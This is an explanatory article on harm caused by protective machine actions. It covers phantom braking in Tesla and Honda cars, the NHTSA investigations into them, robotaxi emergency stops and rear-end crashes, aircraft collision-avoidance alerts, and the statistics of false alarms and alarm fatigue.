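# Protective Machine Actions That Cause Harm: Phantom Braking, Robotaxi Stops and Alarm Fatigue

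## When a protective action is itself a danger

On 20 February 2020 a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour, though no obstacle had triggered the brakes, and one of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024) reports that the shuttle's French maker, EasyMile, found that the steering had deviated slightly, which broke one of the preset rules the vehicle had to follow to keep moving.

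EasyMile said the shuttle had stopped "as it is programmed to do for safety" (Insurance Journal, 2020). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles in ten states. EasyMile then relaxed some of the rules, and its plan for returning to service included seat belts and an audio warning about sudden stops. Smart Columbus (2020), the city's transport programme, expected such changes to reduce sudden stops but not to end them. That was realistic, since a shuttle must still be able to stop suddenly if a child runs into the road.

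The shuttle's stop was a protective action, meaning something a machine does to avert a danger that is present according to its software. Pulling over and sounding an alarm are protective actions too. Cars, robotaxis, airliners and hospital monitors perform them, often as protective reflexes, in which a fixed rule triggers the action within a fraction of a second without further checks. These systems prevent a great deal of harm. For example, cars with automatic brakes hit the vehicle ahead markedly less often than cars without them. But a protective action also affects the people in and around the machine, whether or not the danger was real.

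### From sensor to brake

Several steps lie between a sensor reading and a moving brake pedal. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a system, built on a golf cart, that is simple enough to follow from end to end.

1. A radar measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its signal. The software keeps echoes from within 25 metres ahead and merges those that lie close together and move alike.
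2. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, turns the echoes into tracks. A track counts as confirmed only after it appears in three radar updates in a row, which removes most ghost echoes.
3. The software finds the matching patch of the camera image and measures what share of its pixels are edges. Empty road has few edges and a nearby person or box has many. If the share reaches 2.5%, the obstacle counts as real.
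4. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and subtracts one second as a margin. If less than 2.5 seconds remain and the obstacle is between 3 and 25 metres away, the cart brakes.

Steps 1 to 3 produce the machine's current estimate of what is around it, which engineers call a belief. Belief revision means updating that estimate when new evidence arrives. Step 4 turns the belief into an action.

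A machine's belief about its surroundings can be more or less detailed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two generations of equipment that warns airline pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The older one, TCAS, uses a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and issues a warning if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance fall below fixed limits. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a set of possible positions, each weighted by how likely it is. Its designers derived its alerting policy by balancing safety against needless alerts.

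Driver assistance and automatic emergency braking (AEB) both perform protective actions on the road, and they are easy to confuse because both can slow a car unexpectedly. Driver assistance steers, brakes or keeps distance while a human driver stays responsible. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car in front, is the familiar example. AEB brakes by itself, but only when it calculates that a collision is imminent. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed an inquiry into Tesla's cruise control without identifying any collisions, treats the two as separate systems.

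In a robotaxi, an automated driving system does all the driving, with no human at the wheel. Robotaxis count as Level 4 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means they drive themselves within set limits, such as one city or certain types of road. Because there is no driver to take over, a robotaxi that cannot or should not continue needs to reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition.

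### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive occurs when the machine takes a protective action or sounds an alarm with no danger present, and a miss occurs when danger is present but the machine fails to act or sound an alarm. The threshold is the level of evidence at which the machine acts, such as the 2.5% of edge pixels on the golf cart.

Akula and colleagues tested their camera check on 317 images, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The table gives the errors at four thresholds. The counts at the lowest and highest thresholds follow from their reported precision and recall.

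| Share of edge pixels required | Obstacles missed (of 159) | False confirmations (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 80 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No setting eliminates both, because some harmless scenes have as many edges as some dangerous ones. In the evening, street lamps and reflections added edges to empty patches of road. The check still missed nothing at the 2.5% setting, but only 27% of its confirmations were correct. Better sensors or more evidence can reduce both errors together.

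The golf cart's builders chose the low setting, and the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies but also in all three staged runs where the object stood outside its path. Carmakers have tended to choose a higher setting. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), AEB brakes abruptly and may get the car hit from behind, so its designers accept more misses in return for an extremely low rate of false positives. The last-resort brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) also favors misses over false positives. It fired in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials with crossing traffic, or 1.12%, and missed 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. That miss rate is more defensible in a backup than it would be in a primary safety device, where it would look alarming, because the backup's designers expect the main driving system to have dealt with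 most crossing traffic already.

The right setting depends on how bad each error is. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) assigns a penalty to each and, as an illustration, treats a collision without warning as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Whether a machine should take a protective action depends both on the harm a wrong decision would cause and on the base rate, which is how often the danger is really present when the machine checks for it.

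Suppose a machine makes 10,000 checks, and danger is present in 100 of them. It detects 99% of the dangers, which gives 99 true alarms and one miss. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 9,900 harmless checks, or 990 times. Only 99 of the 1,089 alarms, about 9%, are real. Someone who hears that the machine "catches 99% of dangers" will probably not guess that ten in eleven of its alarms are false.

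In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of dangers detected and *f* the share of harmless checks that set off an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this example, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.1% to 9.2%. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 50%. If danger were ten times rarer and everything else stayed the same, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

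This matters when reading test results, because tests usually include many dangerous situations. The crossing trials in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* had about one avoidable collision for every two harmless passes, so 97% of the brake commands were warranted. If only one crossing in a thousand were heading for a collision, the same error rates would produce about fifteen unwarranted commands for each warranted one.

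A machine can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to 9%, which is well worth a glance at a screen but may not be worth an emergency stop on a motorway.

### Four ways that protection causes harm

A protective action is most plainly a danger when it responds to a threat that isn't there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks whose AEB may brake for nonexistent objects. The agency reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. One report mentions a fatality, although the agency's table lists no deaths. Daimler replied that the vast majority of these activations are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. For the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 187 reports,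 one crash and five injuries. These are reports that may relate to the fault, so they are evidence that the problem exists but little evidence of how common it is. The Columbus shuttle is another example, because it had broken a rule but nobody was in danger until it stopped.

A machine can also fall back to a state that is itself dangerous. In October 2025 a routing error sent a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, onto the US 101 freeway near San Francisco, where that particular car was not qualified to drive. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, at a place with no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, reports that four vehicles went round the stopped car without trouble. After two minutes and 18 seconds a fifth tried to do the same and collided with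 a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The decision not to continue was correct, but the fallback relied on the assumption that a stopped car is safe, which is false in a freeway lane.

Sometimes the emergency is real but the machine misjudges it. In the best-known case, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over after a 2023 collision in San Francisco while a woman was trapped underneath it. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS can make a similar error. It projects both a climb and a descent and chooses the one that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. If the other aircraft's altitude data is wrong, or its pilot does something unexpected, the chosen manoeuvre can bring the two aircraft closer. Such errors are hard to catch from the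 outside because everyone agrees that the machine should act.

Finally, frequent alarms can wear out the people who must respond to them. A non-actionable alarm needs no response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. After many of these, people respond late or not at all. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is best known from hospitals. *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019) reports that too many false warnings make drivers more likely to react badly to later ones or switch the system off, and concludes that false positives can do as much damage as misses. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has issued many nuisance alerts as the airspace around airports has become more crowded, and warn that such alerts distract pilots and erode trust. The harm comes from the buildup of false alarms rather than any single one, so when someone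 eventually fails to respond to a real danger, the record may show only that person's error and not the false alarms that led to it.

### A justified stop that still ends in a crash

A December 2025 crash in Phoenix does not fit neatly into this division. A dog entered the road, a Waymo braked and moved into the right lane, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The dog was a real hazard, and nothing in Understanding AI's account suggests that the software misread the scene. The crash also did not involve alarm fatigue or a car stopping because it was unable to continue.

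It seems better to treat the four ways as ways of failing, and to accept that a protective action can also cause harm without failing. If the category of dangerous fallbacks included any car that slows down in traffic, it would cover nearly every protective action on the road. Hard braking leaves whoever is behind less room to stop, and it throws occupants forward with the same force whether the danger was real or imaginary. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* relays a count from workplace-safety records of more than 20 injuries at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, many of them involving hard braking or other abrupt movements.

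Whether the stop in Phoenix was justified depends on how hard the car braked, how close the other driver was and what the braking saved. Almost anyone would risk a rear-end collision at city speed to avoid hitting a child, but the choice is less obvious for a dog. According to Understanding AI, the Waymo may have braked suddenly enough to surprise the driver behind. That driver may well have been following too closely, which affects who should pay for the damage, but the two cars probably would not have collided if the Waymo had not braked.

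### Induced harm

Induced harm is harm that would not have happened without the protective action. Identifying it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing.

| | The machine acts: no harm | The machine acts: harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the action: no harm** | Needless but harmless action | Induced harm |
| **Without the action: harm** | Prevented harm | Harm not prevented |

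Aviation engineers have for decades compared what happens with a protective system to what would have happened without it. In an evaluation of TCAS at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Drumm (1996) started from the "planned encounter", the course that two aircraft would have followed with no TCAS on board. The evaluation counted a near mid-air collision if the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest point. It could then separate near-collisions that TCAS had failed to resolve from those it had induced. Simulation makes the comparison cleaner. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can replay the same encounter with different means of spotting the other aircraft, so that one run serves as the baseline for another.

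Harm that a protective action fails to prevent is different from harm that it causes. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child was nine and had minor injuries, according to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact. If so, the braking caused none of the harm and very likely made the injuries milder. It is fair to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time, but that question concerns the driving before the emergency.

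Malfunction is also distinct from induced harm. A machine malfunctions when some part of it fails to do what its designers intended, which can happen without any protective action, as when a brake line bursts. Harm can also be induced without a malfunction, as in Columbus, where the safety rule worked as written. The two often occur together. A truck that brakes for a phantom object has malfunctioned and may induce a crash. On US 101, the routing error was the malfunction and the stop was the protective action, and the pickup truck would not have fallen without both.

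That case also shows a weakness in the concept, because claiming that the stop induced the crash requires specifying what the car would have done otherwise. The stop was probably worse than rolling on to a wider stretch of road, but nobody can say whether it was worse than letting an unqualified car drive on among fast traffic in the rain. A simulator can run both versions, but a crash report covers only what happened, so someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise.

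Harmless encounters far outnumber dangerous ones, so a protective system has many more chances to cause harm than to prevent it. In the earlier example of 10,000 checks, 100 involved real dangers. Suppose a system prevents 90 of the 100 accidents that would otherwise follow. If it also causes an equally severe accident in 1% of the 9,900 harmless cases, that adds 99 accidents, nine more than it prevents.

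## Phantom braking in cars with driver assistance

A car that automatically keeps its distance from the traffic ahead checks the road many times a second, and there is almost never a hazard. Phantom braking occurs when the software misjudges a safe moment and brakes although nothing on the road requires it.

Braking for a physical object, such as a bridge or a steel plate over roadworks, is still phantom braking if the car would have passed safely under or over it. Braking far too hard when another driver cuts in is different, because the car is overreacting to a real hazard. Drivers may describe both in the same words, so complaint counts probably mix them.

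NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, defines the alleged defect as emergency braking "with no imminent collision hazard present". This definition suits AEB but would be too broad for adaptive cruise control, which should reduce speed behind a slow lorry long before there is any danger of hitting it.

### Cruise control and emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control continually adjusts the car's speed, but only while it is on. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) runs in the background on every drive and rarely intervenes, but it can brake very hard when it does.

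The slowing NHTSA examined in its Tesla inquiry occurred only while the driver was using cruise control or one of Tesla's larger assistance packages, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road whether or not those features are on, and it gives audible and visual collision warnings when it brakes. A sudden slowdown without a warning therefore suggests that cruise control, rather than AEB, slowed the car.

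The agency did not always treat the two systems as separate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), sent to Tesla midway through the inquiry, grouped false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking and excessive or unrequested braking as a single alleged defect. The agency limited the case to cruise control and related features only in the notice that closed it.

The distinction affects how much false braking is tolerable. AEB exists to prevent crashes, and researchers have measured how many it prevents, whereas cruise control is mainly a convenience. Some false AEB activations may be acceptable in exchange for a large safety benefit, but that benefit doesn't justify cruise control that brakes for shadows.

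### How a car comes to brake for nothing

A radar sends out radio waves, times the echo to measure an object's distance and uses the shift in frequency to measure its speed relative to the car. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so a bridge or a steel plate can produce as clear an echo as a vehicle. A bridge and a stopped vehicle are both stationary, so the gap to either one closes at the car's own speed.

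Height would distinguish a bridge from a stopped vehicle, but many car radars measure height poorly. From a radar mounted half a metre above the road, a bridge with five metres of clearance is only about 2.6 degrees above horizontal at a distance of 100 metres. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers that distance in just over three seconds. A sensor tilted a degree or two up or down can easily misplace the bridge. Engineers can make the software ignore echoes from stationary objects, which removes many phantom obstacles, but then the car may also ignore a broken-down lorry.

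A camera records brightness and colour, so the software has to infer what is solid and how far away it is. The shadow of a bridge or a tree puts a dark, sharp-edged patch across the lane, which image-recognition software can mistake for an object. The golf cart's edge-counting check had a similar weakness with evening reflections.

Many of the Tesla complaints described fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because people often use cruise control on fast roads in daylight. Many reports would therefore mention sun and shadows even if shadows had no effect. A proper test would compare the reported events with uneventful drives on the same roads.

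**Conflicting sensor data.** Cars with several sensors must combine their data, a step engineers call sensor fusion. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 67 papers, noted that data from different sensors can be inconsistent or even completely opposite, which makes the software's predictions unreliable. Designers have to decide in advance what the car should do when, for example, the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not.

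Suppose that each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes, and that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

| Rule for braking | Real obstacles detected | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 90.25% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree nearly eliminates the false reports, but the car then misses almost one real obstacle in ten. Real sensors do worse because conditions such as heavy rain can degrade both at once. Removing the radar ends the disagreements but also removes an independent check on the camera.

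**Wrong predictions about other cars.** The software also has to predict where nearby vehicles will be in the next few seconds. On a road that bends to the left, a car further round the bend in the lane to the right can be straight ahead of the sensor. If the software has not yet allowed for the bend, it treats that car as being in the same lane as the driver's car and brakes. Other drivers who drift towards the lane line cause a similar problem, because the software has to predict whether they will cross it. Ayoub and colleagues cite evidence that cars cutting in can make adaptive cruise control brake too late or too hard.

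In its letter to Honda, NHTSA asked about several of these causes, including overpasses, construction plates and what it called "false target tracks". It also asked about misaligned sensors and interference from other cars' radars. The letter contains no findings about these causes, and the agency has not published figures on how often each is to blame.

In all these cases, the sensors usually collect better data as the car gets closer. The bridge moves above the radar beam, or the camera gets a clearer view of the shadow. The software then corrects its estimate and releases the brakes, which would explain why most of the reported events end within a few seconds.

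### The Tesla investigation, 2022 to 2026

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Owners reported that the cars braked at highway speed without warning and apparently at random, often several times in one drive. None of these owners reported a crash. The agency estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars.

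By the time NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, the number of cars had grown to 695,000. The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own, or about 25,900 incidents without duplicates. NHTSA also counted 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but did not specify which reports the count covered. If it covered all of them, about one car in 200 accounted for all the reports, averaging seven incidents each. That would fit the owners' accounts of repeated braking and suggest that something about particular cars, routes or owners made a report much more likely.

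A typical complaint alleged that the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. Losing 10 miles per hour in three seconds means decelerating at about 0.15 g, which is gentle braking that a following driver would hardly notice. Losing 20 in one second means decelerating at about 0.9 g, which is close to the most that a normal car can manage on a dry road. A following driver might then have to make an emergency stop.

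In its 2024 letter, NHTSA referred to 148 recorded clips of slowdowns already classed as false positives, and asked Tesla for the peak deceleration, duration and speeds in each. The clips are good evidence that at least some of the braking was real and unwarranted, and not a response to a hazard the driver had overlooked. NHTSA's closing notice does not give the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how many events were near the severe end.

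NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency concluded that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

NHTSA was cautious about the cause. Tesla had switched these models from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and the agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" that change. The timing suggests a link, since complaints began to rise in November 2021. But complaints also rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and several news reports, all of which would have prompted owners to report braking they might otherwise have ignored.

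Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but the published figures are not enough to establish what caused the decline. By NHTSA's later count, 314 complaints had arrived before the investigation opened. If the yearly figures also refer to complaints to the agency, then about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening and the end of 2023, and most of that period was after the updates. Many of these could have come in the first weeks of publicity. Later updates may have helped more than the early ones, and some owners may have stopped using cruise control or stopped reporting problems.

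NHTSA closed the case without requiring anything of Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It said the closure did not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

### The Honda investigation

In the same month it opened the Tesla case, NHTSA began investigating false activation of Honda's AEB, called the Collision Mitigation Braking System, in the CR-V and Accord. The agency had already received 278 complaints, some describing large changes of speed, along with reports of six crashes and six incidents involving injury.

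In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, PE22003, to an engineering analysis, EA24002, a stage the Tesla case never reached. Carrier Management (2024) reported that this stage is required before the agency can demand a recall, and that the number of cars under investigation had grown from about 1.7 million to around 3 million.

| | Tesla, PE22002 | Honda, EA24002 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cruise control and related features | AEB |
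| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3 million |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 at the upgrade, 1,397 by July 2024 |
| All reports | About 25,900 incidents | 2,876 |
| Crashes | None identified | 47 |
| Incidents with injury | None identified | 93 |
| State | Closed June 2026, no action required | No published outcome |

The Honda totals date from the upgrade and come from complaints, the company and other reports to NHTSA. As with the Volkswagen reports, the incidents are only possibly linked to the defect, and investigators have not traced all 47 crashes to AEB. Of the complaints made directly to NHTSA, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury.

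Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limits. Ayoub and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of respondents wrongly believed that forward collision warning, which only alerts the driver, would apply the brakes. A driver who misunderstands AEB might well report a justified intervention as a false one, but misunderstanding does not explain why a car would brake on an empty road. Many owners also said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal. A fault that depends on a particular bridge, angle and speed will seldom appear on a dealer's test drive, so a failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that it did not happen.

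The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026. A second one, EA25002, began in January 2025 and covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA listed 475 reports of false AEB activation when it opened this second investigation, with three crashes and eight people injured.

Honda has offered new software for some of the cars in the larger case. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated 24 July, attributed possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to software programming issues in the driver assistance system. A week later, American Honda replaced that explanation, saying instead that the updates "enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how much, the car slows itself. The new version also described the software as covering cruise control and road departure mitigation, while the old one had mentioned only emergency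 braking. The software program numbers were identical in both bulletins, so Honda apparently changed only its description of the remedy.

The update covers 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords, while the federal investigation extends to 2022 models. It is a product update, not a recall. The wording may matter a good deal, because an owner who reads about an enhanced driving experience has less reason to book an appointment than one who learns that the car may brake unexpectedly.

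Honda has done better in court, where a jury found for the company in a class action over phantom braking. According to *Honda's Phantom Braking Legal Battle Is Finally Over After Nearly A Decade*, owners filed the suit in 2018, and it eventually covered nine states and the same model years as the software update. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that Honda had argued that the system helps reduce rear-end collisions and that the owner's manuals set out its limitations. Honda also said the allegations did not reflect the system's "common real-world performance". That could be true of a system that works properly on almost every drive and still brakes dangerously on a few. The verdict settled the owners' legal claims but did not establish how often the cars brake without cause.

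### How many crashes AEB prevents

The best recent estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, and MITRE, an independent body, does the analysis. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 American states. Nine carmakers supplied data, including Honda but not Tesla.

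Cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it. The estimated reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes may involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 8.5%.

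AEB has also improved. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for 2015–17 models to 51.6% for 2021–23 models, in line with the 46% and 52% that PARTS had found earlier in the year in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). These figures show no sign that carmakers have had to give up crash prevention to deal with false braking, though PARTS did not measure false braking.

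There is a complication in how PARTS arrived at its numbers. It had no record of how far each car had travelled, so it used being hit from behind as a stand-in for time spent in traffic. The reasoning is that AEB should stop a car from striking the one ahead but should have no effect on whether another driver strikes it. The basic calculation is

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB).

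If cars without AEB strike other cars as often as they are struck, and cars with AEB strike 509 times for every 1,000 times they are struck, the reduction is 49.1%. PARTS then adjusted for factors such as weather, driver age and speed limit.

Phantom braking undermines the assumption, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose false activations raised the number of times that AEB cars were struck by 5%, from 1,000 to 1,050. The same ratio of striking to struck crashes would then correspond to about 534 striking crashes instead of 509, a true reduction of 46.6%. The 50 extra crashes would make AEB look more effective than it is.

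This falls far short of overturning the result. In the simplified example, AEB would have to increase struck-from-behind crashes by nearly a third to cancel its benefit. PARTS also cites separate comparisons, based on miles travelled, that support its choice of control crash. So AEB very probably prevents far more crashes than it causes. But the study cannot measure how many it causes, and an average over nine carmakers could hide one model that brakes falsely much more often than the rest.

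### Does "no crashes" mean "no hazard"?

The argument for leaving Tesla's cruise control alone was that thousands of incidents had led to no known collision. This is evidence that a typical phantom slowdown is not very dangerous, since otherwise crashes should have turned up. By a common rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its rate is plausibly no higher than about 3/*n*. For 25,900 incidents, that limit is roughly one crash per 8,600.

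The calculation assumes that NHTSA would have learned of every crash, which is doubtful, so collisions may have occurred even though none were identified. After a rear-end crash, the police and insurers tend to look at the driver behind, and the driver in front may not realise that the car braked without cause.

Another reason there were no crashes is that Tesla drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the drivers behind them had left enough room or reacted in time. The same slowdown could lead to a crash with a distracted driver, a wet road or a lorry close behind. The gap a following driver needs depends on speed and reaction time, and the Tesla reports come disproportionately from fast roads, where people may leave longer gaps than they do in town.

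Tesla's record may not be typical of other makes. About 2.4% of the complaints NHTSA had received about Honda's AEB alleged a crash, while none of the 1,182 complaints about Tesla did. At Honda's rate, about 28 of them would have. People who crash have more reason to complain, but that should apply to owners of both makes.

The most likely explanation is that false emergency braking is more violent than false slowing by cruise control. It may also be harder to cancel. With cruise control on, the driver's foot is usually off the accelerator, so pressing the pedal clearly signals the car to keep going, whereas in ordinary driving the foot is already on it. NHTSA asked Honda whether drivers had to release the pedal fully before they could override the brakes, which would be hard for a driver to work out in the second or two available.

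"Low demonstrated hazard" therefore seems a fair description of phantom braking by Tesla's cruise control, at least for crashes, but it would be a mistake to apply it to phantom braking in general.

### Drivers who switch the system off

Phantom braking can also cause harm by leading drivers to turn off safety features. Ayoub and colleagues describe how drivers deliberately disable assistance features they distrust or find annoying. In one study they cite, lane departure warning was off in 67.2% of the vehicles observed, which the researchers attributed to lack of trust and too many false alarms.

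That figure should not be applied to AEB, because a lane warning can sound several times on one journey, while many drivers will rarely or never experience a false emergency stop. It does show how common disuse can become, and the effect may be visible in the crash data. PARTS found no statistically significant reduction in road-departure crashes for cars that had lane departure warning alone. A warning that most people have switched off would prevent few crashes, although the warning may also be ineffective when it is on.

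The evidence for AEB is mostly anecdotal. The Miami Herald reported that some owners in the Honda lawsuit claimed to have stopped driving their cars because of the braking, even though they could have turned the system off at the push of a button. The off button is not a very reassuring defence of the product. Based on the PARTS average, a driver who permanently disables AEB roughly doubles the chance of running into the vehicle ahead, because the risk returns from about 51% of its former level to 100%. Disabling it would be a bad choice for most drivers, but it could be reasonable for the owner of a car that repeatedly brakes hard in fast traffic.

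PARTS had data on whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not on whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Its 49.1% reduction is therefore an average that includes any drivers who had turned AEB off. If it was off in one equipped car in ten, the reduction among the others would be about 55%, and the difference between the two figures would be the protection lost because drivers had turned it off. Nobody has published the real proportion at this scale.

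Any crashes that result from disabling AEB would be almost impossible to trace back to phantom braking. A driver might disable AEB after a frightening stop and run into a queue of traffic months later. The police would record an ordinary rear-end collision, PARTS would count it as a crash by a car equipped with AEB, and investigators looking into false braking would never hear of it. The harm from switching off cruise control is less clear, because the driver goes back to controlling the speed by foot and AEB stays on unless the driver disables that as well.

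## Robotaxis that brake hard and are hit from behind

A Tesla driver can cancel an unwanted slowdown by pressing the accelerator. A robotaxi usually has nobody at the wheel to do that, and it drives mainly on city streets, where cyclists and motorcyclists often ride close behind cars. If it brakes hard without good reason, avoiding a crash depends mostly on the person behind.

### The gap a follower needs

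When a car brakes, the driver behind continues at the same speed until they react. The gap shrinks until the follower has slowed to the speed of the car in front.

Suppose both vehicles start at speed *v*. The car in front brakes at a constant rate *a* until it stops, which takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The follower covers a distance *vt* during the reaction time *t*, then brakes at rate *b* and covers another *v*²/(2*b*). To avoid a collision, the follower must start with a gap of at least

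gap needed = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*a*).

If both brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the follower needs only the distance covered while reacting. This is why driving instructors teach a two-second gap, since most people react faster than that. If the car in front brakes harder, the follower needs more room. (If the follower brakes harder, the closest approach can come while both are still moving, and the formula then gives too small a gap.)

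A car that slows without stopping shortens the gap behind it much less than a car that stops. If the following car slows by the same amount at the same rate, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time.

A car at 70 mph that loses 15 mph in two seconds, in the middle of the range Tesla owners described, decelerates at about 3.4 m/s², or a third of a g. A driver 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of 47 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, the gap shrinks by 10 metres to 37. Braking at only 1 m/s², hardly more than lifting off the accelerator, would still leave 21 metres. A driver who braked as hard as the car in front could take almost seven seconds to react without hitting it. But if the car in front kept braking until it stopped, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked equally hard would use up all 47 metres.

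Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 mph makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s², with a cyclist or motorcyclist five metres behind at the same speed. The rider reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking for a motorcycle and about the limit for a bicycle.

| Time since the robotaxi began braking | Robotaxi's speed | Rider's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 mph | 20 mph | 5.0 m |
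| 0.5 s | 12 mph | 20 mph | 4.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 mph | 20 mph | 1.5 m |
| 1.2 s | 1 mph | 17 mph | 0 m |

The rider has barely begun to brake and is still doing about 17 mph on impact. The robotaxi is moving at 1 mph, so the closing speed is about 16 mph. The formula gives a required gap of 9.9 metres, about twice the actual gap.

Only the slower case ends in a crash, because the rider was just 0.56 seconds behind and the robotaxi lost most of its speed before the rider could react. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the rider would have stayed two metres clear, but the robotaxi would have taken 13.3 metres to stop instead of 5.7. The gentler braking would be better on an empty road, but the robotaxi would hit a child standing eight metres ahead.

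### The Cruise investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE22014 on 12 December 2022, after three reports of vehicles running into the back of Cruise's cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) states that in each case the software had braked hard in response to another road user who was quickly approaching from behind. All three cars had a safety driver in the driver's seat. The investigation also covered a separate problem, robotaxis that became stuck on the road.

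NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), reports that the agency counted 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's software and determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of the crashes caused an injury, and all four involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else without a vehicle body around them).

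Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. The investigators selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total includes any stop that saved somebody's life, and the ratio is not the risk of needless braking. If only one event in ten was needless, and all ten crashes came from those, the risk would be one crash in 76 needless stops. NHTSA did not publish the number of needless stops or the miles the cars had driven, so neither the risk per needless stop nor the rate per mile can be calculated.

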